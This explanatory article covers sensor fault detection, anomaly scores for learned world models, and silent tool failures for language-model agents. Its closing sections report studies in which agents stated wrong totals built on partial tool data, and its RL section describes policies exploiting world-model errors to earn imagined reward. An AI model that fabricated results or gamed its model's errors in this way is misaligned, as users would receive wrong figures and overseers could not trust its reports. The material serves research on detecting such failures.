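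Analysing this residual alone cannot separate the two causes. Hajiyev and Caliskan describe a similar problem in aircraft in *Sensor/actuator fault diagnosis based on statistical analysis of innovation sequence*. A fault in either a sensor or an actuator (a part that moves something) changes the test statistics of an ordinary Kalman filter.

A flow meter where the outlet pipe leaves the tank would distinguish a leak further along the pipe from a drifting gauge. It would show 12 litres a second if the pipe were leaking and 10 if the gauge were drifting. Water escaping through a hole in the tank's wall would bypass the meter, so the controller would need a second level gauge to rule that out.

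Oceanographers can check satellite measurements of sea height against separate measurements of the ocean's mass and expansion. Other satellites measure gravity, which shows where the ocean's mass is, and floats measure temperature and salinity, which show how much the water has expanded. The total change in height should equal the change due to mass plus the change due to expansion.

According to *Contributions of Altimetry and Argo to Non-Closure* (2021), this balance held worldwide from 1993 to 2016, within the uncertainty of the data, but not after that. Errors in the height measurements alone could not explain the gap. Salinity data from different products had begun to disagree strongly, and leaving salinity out of the calculation improved the balance by about 40%, which suggested a sensor fault.

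In the North Atlantic, where the gap was large, researchers also suspected drifting salinity sensors. Song, Cazenave and colleagues (2026), in *North Atlantic sea level budget revisited*, found that the model was part of the problem, because the sum left out warming below 2,000 m, where the floats' measurements stop. Including an estimate of this deep warming reduced the gap by 30%. When they also replaced the satellite gravity data with an estimate from CIGAR, a reconstruction that combines an ocean model with past measurements, the balance held within the uncertainties. They think some of the salinity change between 2010 and 2016 may have been real, with sensor errors possibly contributing later.

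So faulty sensors, an incomplete model and a changing ocean may each be part of the explanation. Song and colleagues' result depends heavily on CIGAR, which also supplied the estimate of deep warming. A second reconstruction, ORAS5, shows only weak and patchy changes at those depths, and only measurements from the deep ocean can decide between the two reconstructions. One of the salinity products filters out readings that differ from historical values by more than a set amount. This removes much of the drift, but it would also remove a real change of the same size.

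### Finding the part that failed

Detecting a fault takes one residual, but finding its source, which engineers call fault isolation, usually takes several. If the tank has a level gauge and a flow meter on each pipe, and the controller knows what flow each valve setting should produce, the controller can make three comparisons, and each fault disturbs a different set of them.

| Fault | Gauge disagrees with the mass balance | Inflow meter disagrees with the inlet valve setting | Outflow meter disagrees with the outlet valve setting |
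|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge drifts | Yes | No | No |
| Inflow meter misreads | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outflow meter misreads | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inlet valve sticks | No | Yes | No |
| Outlet pipe cracks beyond the meter | No | No | Yes |
| Tank wall leaks | Yes | No | No |

A stuck inlet valve doesn't make the mass balance inaccurate, because the balance uses the measured flows. The meter records the lower inflow, and the balance correctly predicts a lower level.

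Four of the six faults each produce a distinct pattern, but a drifting gauge and a leaking wall produce the same one. A second gauge would distinguish them, because the two gauges would disagree only if one had drifted. The patterns are also reliable only when there is a single fault. If the gauge drifts while the inlet valve is stuck, the result looks like a faulty inflow meter.

Before building anything, designers can use software to work out which faults a set of sensors can detect and which it can tell apart. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) describes a method for this that needs only a list of which variables appear in each of the model's equations, with no numerical values.

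Another approach uses a bank of filters, each designed to respond to one fault and ignore the others. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* that each filter treats the other faults as disturbances and cancels their effects. This method can handle simultaneous faults, but it requires at least as many measured outputs as faults. If there are too few outputs, designers can group some of the faults together. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) adds that a filter should also estimate the fault's size, because partial and total failures may require different responses.

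Some faults can be told apart only when conditions change. Suppose a car's steering turns the wheels by 9° when the computer commands 10°. The steering may be delivering 90% of every command, or it may have a constant offset of −1°. On a long steady bend, the command stays at 10°, so the computer can't tell which fault it has, however much data it collects. At a command of 20°, the first fault gives 18° and the second gives 19°.

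Sheikhi and colleagues report that filters of this kind estimated both sorts of steering fault within 0.15 seconds on a real Renault test car. That is much faster than a human driver reacts. Results were weaker for a robot arm that handles computer chips. Researchers could reliably detect a tilt only above about 2°, and missed tilts of a few thousandths of a radian (one thousandth is about 0.06°). Performance depends on how large the fault is compared with the noise and the errors in the model, so the car result is a poor guide to how well the filters will work on other machines.

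### How feedback control hides faults

In the examples so far, the controller has read the gauge without acting on it. Normally, it would adjust the inflow to keep the displayed level at 1.50 m, which would hide both the leak and the drift.

If the cracked outlet pipe leaks 2 litres a second, the controller lets in an extra 2 litres a second, and both the display and the water level stay at 1.50 m. If the gauge instead drifts downwards by 1 mm a second, the controller again lets in an extra 2 litres a second and the display stays at 1.50 m, but the water rises by 1 mm a second and overflows the 2 m tank after 500 seconds. The fans at Three Mile Island had a similar effect when they held down the pressure in the containment building.

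In both cases the fault shows in the controller's actions instead of the level, because the inflow is 2 litres a second higher than usual. A monitor that looks only at the level will miss this, so the residual has to include what the controller did. With the drifting gauge, the meters show 12 litres a second entering and 10 leaving, so the balance predicts a rising level, but the display stays flat. With the leak, the meters show 12 entering and 12 leaving, which agrees with the flat display, but the outflow is too high for the valve's setting.

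An agent can run the same check on its own behaviour without a full model. If it needs more and more effort to get the same displayed result, either conditions have changed or the display is wrong.

### Faults that no residual can reveal

Sheikhi and colleagues define a fault as detectable if it produces readings that a healthy system could not. If a healthy system could have produced exactly the same readings, no calculation on them will find the fault. This can happen in several ways in the tank:

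- The gauge has always read 10 cm too high. A mass balance predicts changes in level, and the changes are correct. Someone has to measure the depth independently, for example with a dipstick.
- The gauge freezes while the level is constant. The fault produces no residual until the water moves.
- Two errors cancel out. If both flow meters read 5% high and the flows are equal, their difference is still zero.

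An agent can sometimes expose a hidden fault by acting. If the controller closes the inlet for 30 seconds while 10 litres a second flow out, the level should drop by 15 cm. A frozen gauge will show no change. Sheikhi and colleagues call this active diagnosis, and consider it promising but underexplored. It can also help tell the drifting gauge from the leaking wall. Lowering the water level slows a leak, and stops it once the level is below the hole, but there is no reason to expect it to slow or stop a gauge's drift. The agent has to be sure that the test is safe, which is easier with a water tank than with an aircraft.

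Other faults are detectable in principle but too small to find in practice. With H = 20, a leak of 0.2 litres a second, or 720 litres an hour, would trigger the cumulative-sum test after about 2,500 readings on average. A tank with no leak would trigger it after about 4,300, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a leak.

Pipeline operators have this problem on a larger scale. The *Fact Sheet* on leak detection from PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, notes that operators typically use volume or mass balances to find small leaks, but that some leaks are below the alarm threshold. *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports on a 2012 federal study which found that control rooms identified only 17% of leaks in hazardous liquid pipelines and 16% in gas transmission pipelines. Members of the public were more likely than the companies'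 detection systems to identify a spill.

These figures are old and cover control rooms as a whole, not just mass balances. They also don't show how often the equipment would have raised an alarm if nobody had reported the leak first. Even so, they are a good reason to keep people inspecting the pipeline itself.

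## Recognising when a learned world model cannot be trusted

The mass balance of a tank holds at any fill level. Engineers have no equally simple equation for how a robot's feet interact with gravel, so many agents learn their world model from recorded experience. A neural network predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It produces a prediction even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and that prediction can look as precise as a reliable one when it is little more than a guess.

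An agent can look for signs that its learned world model is unreliable by comparing its inputs with the training data or by estimating how uncertain the model's predictions are.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input, and the score should be higher the less the input resembles the training data. The simplest scores measure distance from the training average. If the tank's level averaged 1.50 m in the training data, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a reading of 1.54 m is two standard deviations away and scores 2² = 4. A reading of 1.40 m is five standard deviations away and scores 5² = 25.

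For several measurements at once, the Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how they vary together:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how closely the readings move together. Suppose a higher level pushes more water through the outlet, so level and outflow have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the score is 4.2. If the level is two standard deviations above average and the outflow is two below, the score is 80. Each reading on its own is equally unusual in both cases, but the tank hardly ever produces a high level with a low outflow.

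Distance from the average works badly when normal data form separate clusters. If operators keep the tank at 1.50 m by day and 0.80 m at night, the average is about 1.15 m, a level the tank is almost never at. A density score avoids this problem by estimating how common similar inputs were in the training data. Another option is the distance to the nearest training example. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) applies this to a robot reaching for a door handle. The detector compares each camera image with images from normal runs and flags the new image if its closest match is too far away.

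A reconstruction score uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal data, it should rebuild normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the score is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version. For the tank, an autoencoder could compress level and outflow into a single number, their position along the line on which they rise together. It would rebuild readings of +2 and +2 standard deviations perfectly, but it would rebuild +2 and −2 as 0 and 0, a squared error of 8. It would also rebuild +10 and +10 perfectly, although those readings are far outside the training data. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of tests for such detectors, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn that autoencoders can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well.

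### Where to set the alarm

Designers usually choose a threshold by recording scores while the system runs normally. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs of each task and sets the threshold at the highest score in any of them. If a new run is also normal and takes place in the same conditions, it is as likely as each of those 19 to contain the highest score. The chance of a false alarm during the new run is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%, however the scores are distributed.

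A threshold for detecting anomalies can become unreliable when conditions change. In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025), researchers set a threshold that 1% of normal data exceeded in one robot simulator, then tested it in another. The false-alarm rate was still 1% on flat ground but reached 7% on rough ground. The best detector missed about one in five real anomalies on rough ground, compared with a few per cent on flat ground.

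A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 7% matters a lot when faults are rare. If one stretch of data in 1,000 contains a fault and the detector catches 80% of faults, about one alarm in 13 is real at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with about one in 88 at 7%. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns or teach operators to disregard alerts.

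### A frozen sensor can look normal

If the tank's gauge freezes at 1.50 m, its distance score is zero. The density score is also low, because readings near 1.50 m were common in training, and an autoencoder will reconstruct such a common value accurately. If the gauge is working and the water falls to 1.40 m, the distance score is 25. So the detector raises an alarm about the working gauge but not about the frozen one.

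Designers can reduce this blind spot by building the variation check or the mass balance into the score and giving it recent variation or both flows as extra inputs. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors. One of them samples several predictions of the next state and uses the smallest error as its score, much like the residual test but with a learned model instead of an equation.

Mittag and colleagues tested their detectors on an agent trained to land a spacecraft in a game. Several detectors accurately identified altered observations and sudden changes of regime. Delayed observations were difficult to detect, probably because each one is a real observation from a few moments earlier. Changes in how the craft responded to its controls were also difficult to detect.

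*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) compares two monitors on a simulated four-legged robot with sensor faults that included offsets, stuck readings, drift and dropouts. The first monitor counted readings more than two standard deviations from the normal value for that point in the robot's stride. It raised no alarms in 640 faulty episodes.

The second monitor measured how the readings affected the robot's movements. It used a simple model of the robot's policy, the rule that chooses its actions. The model split each joint command into a regular gait and a correction, and calculated each sensor's contribution to the correction. When corrections were abnormal, the monitor identified the sensor that had contributed most to the abnormality. It raised an alarm in 454 of the 640 faulty episodes and in none of 64 fault-free ones, some of which included noise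 or a push. Repairing the suspect sensor's readings raised the number of successful walking episodes from 259 to 382.

The comparison probably favours the second monitor, because Ziegler and colleagues tried only one threshold for the first and chose some of the faults after seeing how well an early version of the second handled them. The result combines all fault types, so it doesn't show how well either monitor handles stuck readings alone. A different model of the policy predicted the robot's normal actions equally well, but identified the right sensor for only 5 of 37 faults, compared with 27. A model's accuracy in normal operation is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help find faults.

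### Why errors grow in imagined sequences

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Trials on a real robot are slow and can break it, so in model-based reinforcement learning the agent practises partly in its world model. The model predicts a state, the policy picks an action, and the model predicts the next state from its own last prediction. Researchers call this imagined sequence a rollout.

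Each prediction in a rollout adds a small error and also passes on the errors before it. In a simple case:

new error = L × old error + ε

ε is the error that the model adds at each step, and L describes whether the process shrinks or magnifies a difference in its starting state. The table shows the total error when ε is 1 mm.

| L | Example | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A tank whose outflow rises with its level | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
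| 1.0 | A tank with fixed flows | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | The tip of a pole that is toppling | 16 mm | 1.2 m |

The same model error is harmless in the first tank but ruinous for the pole, so a model's accuracy over one step doesn't show how far ahead an agent can use it.

### Why a policy finds the model's mistakes

Suppose an agent earns reward for every centimetre of water it stores in a tank that overflows at 2 m, and its training data cover levels from 1.2 to 1.8 m. Its world model learns that opening the inlet raises the level, but it has no examples of a full tank, so it may predict a level of 2.30 m. If it does, a policy trained in this model will learn to leave the inlet open. This is called model exploitation. The agent need not intend it, because training favours whatever earns a high predicted reward, and some of the highest predicted rewards come from the model's errors.

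Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose 100 plans are all equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model will overrate the best-looking plan by about 2.5 points. With 10,000 plans, it will overrate it by nearly 3.9, so searching more plans makes the overestimate worse.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, express the problem as a bound:

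true return ≥ imagined return − C

The return is the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. C grows with the length of the rollout and with the model's worst error in the region where the agent uses it. An agent can keep C small by using short rollouts, although this may make it short-sighted. It can also use the model only where the model is accurate, if it can tell where that is.

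### Measuring disagreement

A common way is to train several models and see whether they agree. Each model in this ensemble learns from a different random sample of the same data. Where data are plentiful, the models should make similar predictions. Where data are scarce, they have to extrapolate, and they tend to do so differently. With M models, one measure of disagreement is the variance of their predictions:

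disagreement = (1/M) × Σ ‖prediction − average prediction‖²

Suppose that five models predict the tank's next level. For a familiar state, they predict 1.49, 1.50, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.51 m, a variance of 0.4 cm². For an unfamiliar state, they predict 1.30, 1.45, 1.50, 1.60 and 1.65 m, a variance of 150 cm². The average is 1.50 m in both cases, so an agent that used only the average would not detect that the models disagree more about the unfamiliar state.

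In many ensembles, each network predicts a bell curve instead of a single value. The width of the curve represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between networks represents epistemic uncertainty.

Like redundant sensors, the models can all fail for the same reason. If the gauge read 10 cm too high while the training data were collected, all five models will have learned the same wrong levels, and their predictions will agree.

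### Planning with an uncertain model, 2018 to 2020

PETS (Chua et al., 2018) made this kind of ensemble popular for control. It repeatedly plans its actions by using the model to simulate what each plan would lead to, rather than learning a policy. At each simulated step, it picks one of the networks at random to make the prediction, so the simulated outcomes vary widely when a plan leads to unfamiliar states.

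Three methods from the next two years limit the damage from a bad model. MBPO, from Janner and colleagues in 2019, trains a policy on short model rollouts. On some tasks it lengthens them during training, but on a fixed schedule, without checking whether the model has become reliable enough.

MOPO, from Yu and colleagues in 2020, reduces the reward where the model is uncertain:

adjusted reward = imagined reward − λ × uncertainty

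Suppose that one plan has an imagined reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, while another has a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The agent subtracts λ times the uncertainty from each reward and picks the plan with the higher score. With λ = 0 it picks the first plan. With λ = 1 the plans score 6 and 7.5, so it picks the second. λ is hard to choose because too low a value lets the agent exploit the model's errors, while too high a value makes it avoid anything new. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) used such a penalty to train a policy for a simulated four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. As λ rose, the gap between imagined and simulated performance shrank, and so did the imagined reward.

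MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) halts a rollout when the largest difference between any two models' predictions exceeds a threshold. In the example, that difference is 2 cm for the familiar state and 35 cm for the unfamiliar one, so with a threshold of 10 cm the rollout continues from the first and stops at the second.

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested planning with and without MOReL's halting rule. Agents already trained with MBPO used their learned models to plan before each action, allowing for unfavourable changes in the predicted states. Planning with the rule helped a simulated robot arm cope with changes to its mechanics, but planning without it made the arm perform worse than not planning.

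### Where to trust a model, and for how long

A rollout can go wrong by entering an unfamiliar state or by accumulating many small errors in familiar ones. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore use two limits, one on the uncertainty of any single step and one on the total. Suppose the limits are 5 and 20. A rollout whose third step has an uncertainty of 6 stops there. A rollout with an uncertainty of 2 at every step never exceeds the single-step limit, but stops after ten steps because the total has reached 20.

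Infoprop also corrects a problem caused by picking networks at random, as PETS does. Random picking mixes the networks' disagreement into the simulated randomness, which makes the simulated world more erratic than the real one. Infoprop treats the networks like noisy sensors measuring the same thing. It combines their predictions into one estimate and separately tracks how much information the rollout has lost.

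The group used Infoprop to train a small one-wheeled robot to race. After 11 minutes of real driving, the learned policy substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model. In other work, the group trained a safety filter that changes an agent's actions if they would lead to a failure or into a region where the model is uncertain. This reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that only keep the average number of failures below a set limit. The filter offers no strict guarantee, and the whole approach assumes that high disagreement is a good indicator of large errors.

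Disagreement can also help train the model. Zymla and colleagues trained a model to predict up to 32 steps ahead, but cut a rollout short once five parts of the network disagreed too much. The rollouts were short early in training and grew as the model improved. The table compares this method with fixed-length rollouts, with errors in standard deviations of the data.

| Training rollouts | Steps needed to match the fixed 32-step accuracy | Final error over 32 steps | Final error over 160 steps |
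|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 3,250 | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Always 8 steps | 1,090 | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Cut short by disagreement | 924 | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The adaptive method used 72% fewer rollout steps than the fixed 32-step method and had the lowest error over long forecasts. But when Zymla and colleagues replayed the same sequence of rollout lengths without measuring disagreement, the model was just as accurate, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and finishing with long ones. Measuring disagreement was useful because it produced a good schedule automatically, but the experiment is not evidence that disagreement can identify bad predictions once a robot is in use.

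### When disagreement falls and the error grows

Most of the evidence that ensembles work comes from models that use a robot's joint positions and speeds. An agent that learns from camera images usually compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and runs its rollouts in latent states instead of images. The widely used Dreamer family of agents works this way.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement still works in these models. They trained Dreamer-style agents on four simulated tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping robot, with five training runs per task. They also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state. Then they chose the starting states with the lowest and highest disagreement, used the model to predict 50 steps from each, and carried out the same actions in the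 simulator to see where the body actually went.

Errors in body position accumulated whether the rollouts started from familiar or unfamiliar states. In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it correctly started high but quickly fell to the same low level while the error kept growing. A threshold on disagreement would have classified the later part of these rollouts as reliable.

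Berger and colleagues think that the model pulls rollouts back towards states that were common in training. Suppose a tank model was trained only on levels close to 1.50 m and starts from 0.90 m. It might predict that the level returns to 1.50 m within a few steps, although nothing is refilling the tank. From then on, the five networks' predictions agree, and they are correct for a tank at 1.50 m. The error was the jump back to 1.50 m, and a score calculated only from the current step no longer includes it.

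The models also systematically overestimated rewards in these rollouts. The common training states may include many successful states, because a trained agent spends much of its time doing well. Since a Dreamer agent learns its policy from such rollouts, it may learn from predicted successes that would not happen in the real environment.

The evidence for the pull is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch between error and disagreement. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe the pull as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The problem is also limited to long rollouts without new data. When the model received a fresh image at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate and those from unfamiliar states improved.

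### Counting the evidence behind a prediction

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, argue that the shape of a prediction is the wrong place to look for uncertainty. A model may know a scene and an action separately but have no experience of them together, and still make a sharp prediction. Their Lucid World Model keeps the prediction separate from the amount of evidence behind it:

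doubt u = W / (W + S)

S is the amount of evidence for what happens after a given action in a given scene. W is a constant that sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the doubt, u, and is 2 in most of their models. With W = 2, u is 2/200 = 0.01 when S = 198, 2/10 = 0.2 when S = 8, and 1 when there is no evidence.

The model then mixes what it has learned with a uniform guess over the K possible outcomes:

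prediction = (1 − u) × learned proportions + u / K

Suppose the agent has tried an action eight times and seen the first of three possible outcomes six times, the second twice and the third never. The learned proportions are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With u = 0.2, the predicted probabilities are about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. A standard Dreamer model also mixes in a uniform guess, but its share is always 1%. In this formula, a 1% share corresponds to 198 units of evidence, and Dreamer uses it for every prediction, including those about things the agent has never tried.

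In a lookup table, S would be the number of times the agent had tried the action in that scene. A neural network doesn't store such a count, so Wen and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes the evidence towards zero, while fitting real experience keeps it from falling for combinations of scene and action the agent has met. They prove that this works when each combination has its own entry in a table, but for a network, where combinations share the same parameters, they support it with experiments.

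Doubt carries over from one imagined step to the next. The trust in a step with doubt u is (1 − u) / 0.99, which equals 1 at the minimum doubt of 0.01. The trust in a rollout is the product of the trust in all its steps so far. At u = 0.2, each step has a trust of about 0.81, and ten such steps leave about 0.12. Two steps at u = 0.4 leave about 0.37, and later familiar steps cannot raise it. This addresses the problem in *Biased Dreams*, where a rollout seemed reliable again as soon as it returned to familiar states.

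### How well the doubt score works

Wen and colleagues added their method to four existing world models and ran two tests, each comparing it with 11 other measures of uncertainty. Some measures were used in both tests, so there were 17 in total. In one test, they trained agents in a maze and then opened the door to a sealed room. The table shows how well each measure separated views of the new room from familiar views. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

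| World model | Lucid doubt score | Best of the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Many of the other measures scored well below 0.5, so they rated the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze. The room had the same walls as everywhere else, so the predictions there were sharp. On DreamerV3, three independently trained models scored only 0.21, although they took three times as much computation to run.

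The other test replaced the actions in a rollout with random ones and measured how much each score rose. The doubt score rose the most in all 16 comparisons. Its lead was sometimes wide, but in one comparison it rose 1.15 times while another score rose 1.14 times.

In tests with a simulated cheetah that sometimes falls over, the doubt score raised an alarm before each of 20 consecutive falls, by a median of four steps. The entropy of the same predictions, a standard measure of how spread out they are, gave no warning before any fall. This is strong evidence that the two measures differ, but 20 falls are too few to show that the alarm is almost perfect. An alarm that misses 14% of falls would still catch 20 independent falls in a row about 5% of the time. The count of detected falls also doesn't show how often the alarm sounds when no fall follows.

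Wen and colleagues also let an agent act on its uncertainty. They repainted the far half of a dead end in the maze without moving any walls, then ran the same trained agent twice from the same starting conditions. In the first run, the agent ignored its uncertainty, circled the repainted room and reached the goal after 362 steps. In the second, it was set to turn round whenever its uncertainty stayed above the alarm level for three frames. It turned at step 24 and reached the goal after 190 steps.

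This result comes from a single pair of runs in a setting that suits the rule. The unfamiliar room was a dead end, so leaving it early was right. If the goal had been inside the room, the same rule could have kept the agent from reaching it.

A broader test showed a much smaller benefit. In Crafter, a survival game, the agent imagined eight possible futures at every step and chose the best. Over 50 trials of 1,000 steps, weighting the futures by trust reduced deaths by about 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps. The weighting changed the agent's choice at 43% of steps, so most of these changes probably had little effect on its survival.

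The doubt score is also not a direct measure of error. In one training run, the doubt for a single step halved while the error fell almost 25-fold. In a long rollout, much of what trust captures is how many steps have passed. When Wen and colleagues discarded the least trusted fifth of imagined steps, the error of the rest fell by up to 32% on one task, but discarding the deepest steps worked about as well in a similar test on three tasks. Comparing only steps at the same depth gives a fairer estimate of what trust adds. In that comparison, discarding the least trusted steps removed 11% of the error on average, more than any other measure they tried.

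### Has the sensor, the model or the world changed?

The Lucid World Model's alarm fired when researchers repainted a room, when they opened a new one, and when night fell in Crafter. These changes call for different responses. The old map is still right after a repainting, but the agent needs to add a newly opened room to it. At nightfall, the agent may need to be more careful until morning. A failing camera could darken the picture in much the same way, and the agent would then need to stop relying on the camera.

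*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates sensory shifts, which change what the agent observes but not how the world behaves, from semantic shifts, which change how the world behaves. For a car trained by day, driving at night is a sensory shift, while a loss of tyre grip is a semantic one. Either can produce an unusual input, so an anomaly score alone can't show which has occurred. Even a monitor that identifies a suspect sensor has this problem. Ziegler and colleagues tested theirs on sensor faults and pushes, but a worn joint might also produce abnormal corrections, which the monitor would attribute to a sensor.

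A learned model can be wrong about conditions outside its training data, which was less of a concern with the mass balance. If the model predicts a level of 1.50 m and the gauge shows 1.20 m, the gauge may be faulty or the tank may be leaking, as before. But the tank may also be behaving normally at valve settings the model never saw in training.

If a second gauge of a different kind also shows 1.20 m, the first gauge is probably right, and the agent can search the model's training records for similar levels and valve settings. If the model predicted those cases well, something in the tank has probably changed since. If there are no such cases, the agent cannot tell a leak from a gap in the model's training data, and it needs a test such as closing both valves. The level will keep falling if the tank's wall is leaking below the waterline, and will stay still if the model had never learned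 how the tank behaves at those settings.

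## Catching tool results that are wrong but carry no error

A language-model agent learns about the world mainly from the text its tools return, and a tool can fail without reporting an error, as the tank's frozen gauge did.

### How a tool result reaches the model

When a model calls a tool, the harness runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads in full before it acts again. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, point out that a failure reaches the model only as text in this conversation. When they repeated explicit error messages in a new turn with a sentence of advice, success on one benchmark rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. The change made no measurable difference on a second set of tasks, which included silent faults, where there is no error message to repeat.

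Many tools are APIs, the interfaces through which programs query online services. Every response carries a status code, and 200 means that the server handled the request without an error, but not that it applied every condition in the request. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four similar queries to a commercial service that searches for people by job and company size, and all four returned status 200.

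| Seniority | Company size | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (no filter) | 160,884 |

The service's term is "vp", so "vice_president" matched nobody. The third query used a hyphen in a range where the service expects a comma, so the service dropped the size filter and returned the same count as with no filter. This mistake is more dangerous, because a careful agent might question a count of zero but has little reason to question 160,884.

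A service is much more likely to reject a bad value if its rules are machine-readable. An API's schema is a machine-readable description of its parameters. If the schema lists the allowed values, software can reject anything else and name the valid options, but no software enforces a rule that appears only in the documentation's prose. Across services from 27 vendors, Li and colleagues found no silent failures in 111 tests of machine-readable rules, but 44 in 61 tests of rules stated only in prose. Nearly all the rejections came from software at Monid, an intermediary that checks requests before passing them on. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, but the result is to be expected, since a validator can enforce only the rules it has.

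One parameter's description gave a single example of an accepted value, "executive". When twelve models had to search for people in other departments, they chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. After the researchers listed the accepted values in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed. This repair takes little work, but usually only the service's owner can make it.

### Silent faults in 11 of 15 public services

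In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs for wrong results that carry no error. They sent each a correct query and then the same query with a plausible mistake in the filter's name. Ten of the 15 ignored the misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count.

| Service | Correct count | Count with the misnamed filter | Ratio |
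|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 4,225 | 2,921,148 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 666 | 55,460 | 83 |
| Europe PMC (research papers) | 15,436 | 291,095 | 19 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 11,212 | 18,185 | 1.6 |

An agent that knows some chemistry might doubt the first of these counts, but it would need to know a lot about wildlife records to doubt the last.

Three services also ignored filters with mistyped values, such as a bad date. Of the 14 services that the researchers could test for shortened results, six returned fewer records than requested without an error. In all, 11 of the 15 services had at least one of these faults. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, describes how an API can return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent then reports them as "the records", as if they were complete.

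### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service. Most of its 1,920 trials included one fault. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced explicit errors. The fourth kind of fault corrupted a correct result without producing an error, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A separate model then read the agent's next message, without being told whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

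| Tool result | Trials analysed | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents often complained when nothing was wrong. If they would have complained about 26.8% of the corrupted values anyway, the corruption itself caused a reaction in only about 44% of the remaining cases: (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8).

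The three explicit faults called for different responses, but agents noticed them at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message. To notice a wrong value that comes without one, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as a fuel reading with the size of the tank.

Corrupted values had little effect on what the agents did to their environment. After a silent fault, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run, while two fault-free runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. But this measure doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on, the environment is unchanged but the user has the wrong number.

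In a test with one pair of models, adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check each result did not improve detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

### Answers built on partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) graded the agent's final answer instead of its reaction. Four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, with nine kinds of fault. Across 2,100 faulted runs, 45.6% of answers were correct, 37.1% were honest reports of failure and 17.3% were fabrications, defined as asserting a wrong or unsupported value. The table shows five of the nine faults.

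| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent correctly added real numbers, but the user still gets a wrong total.

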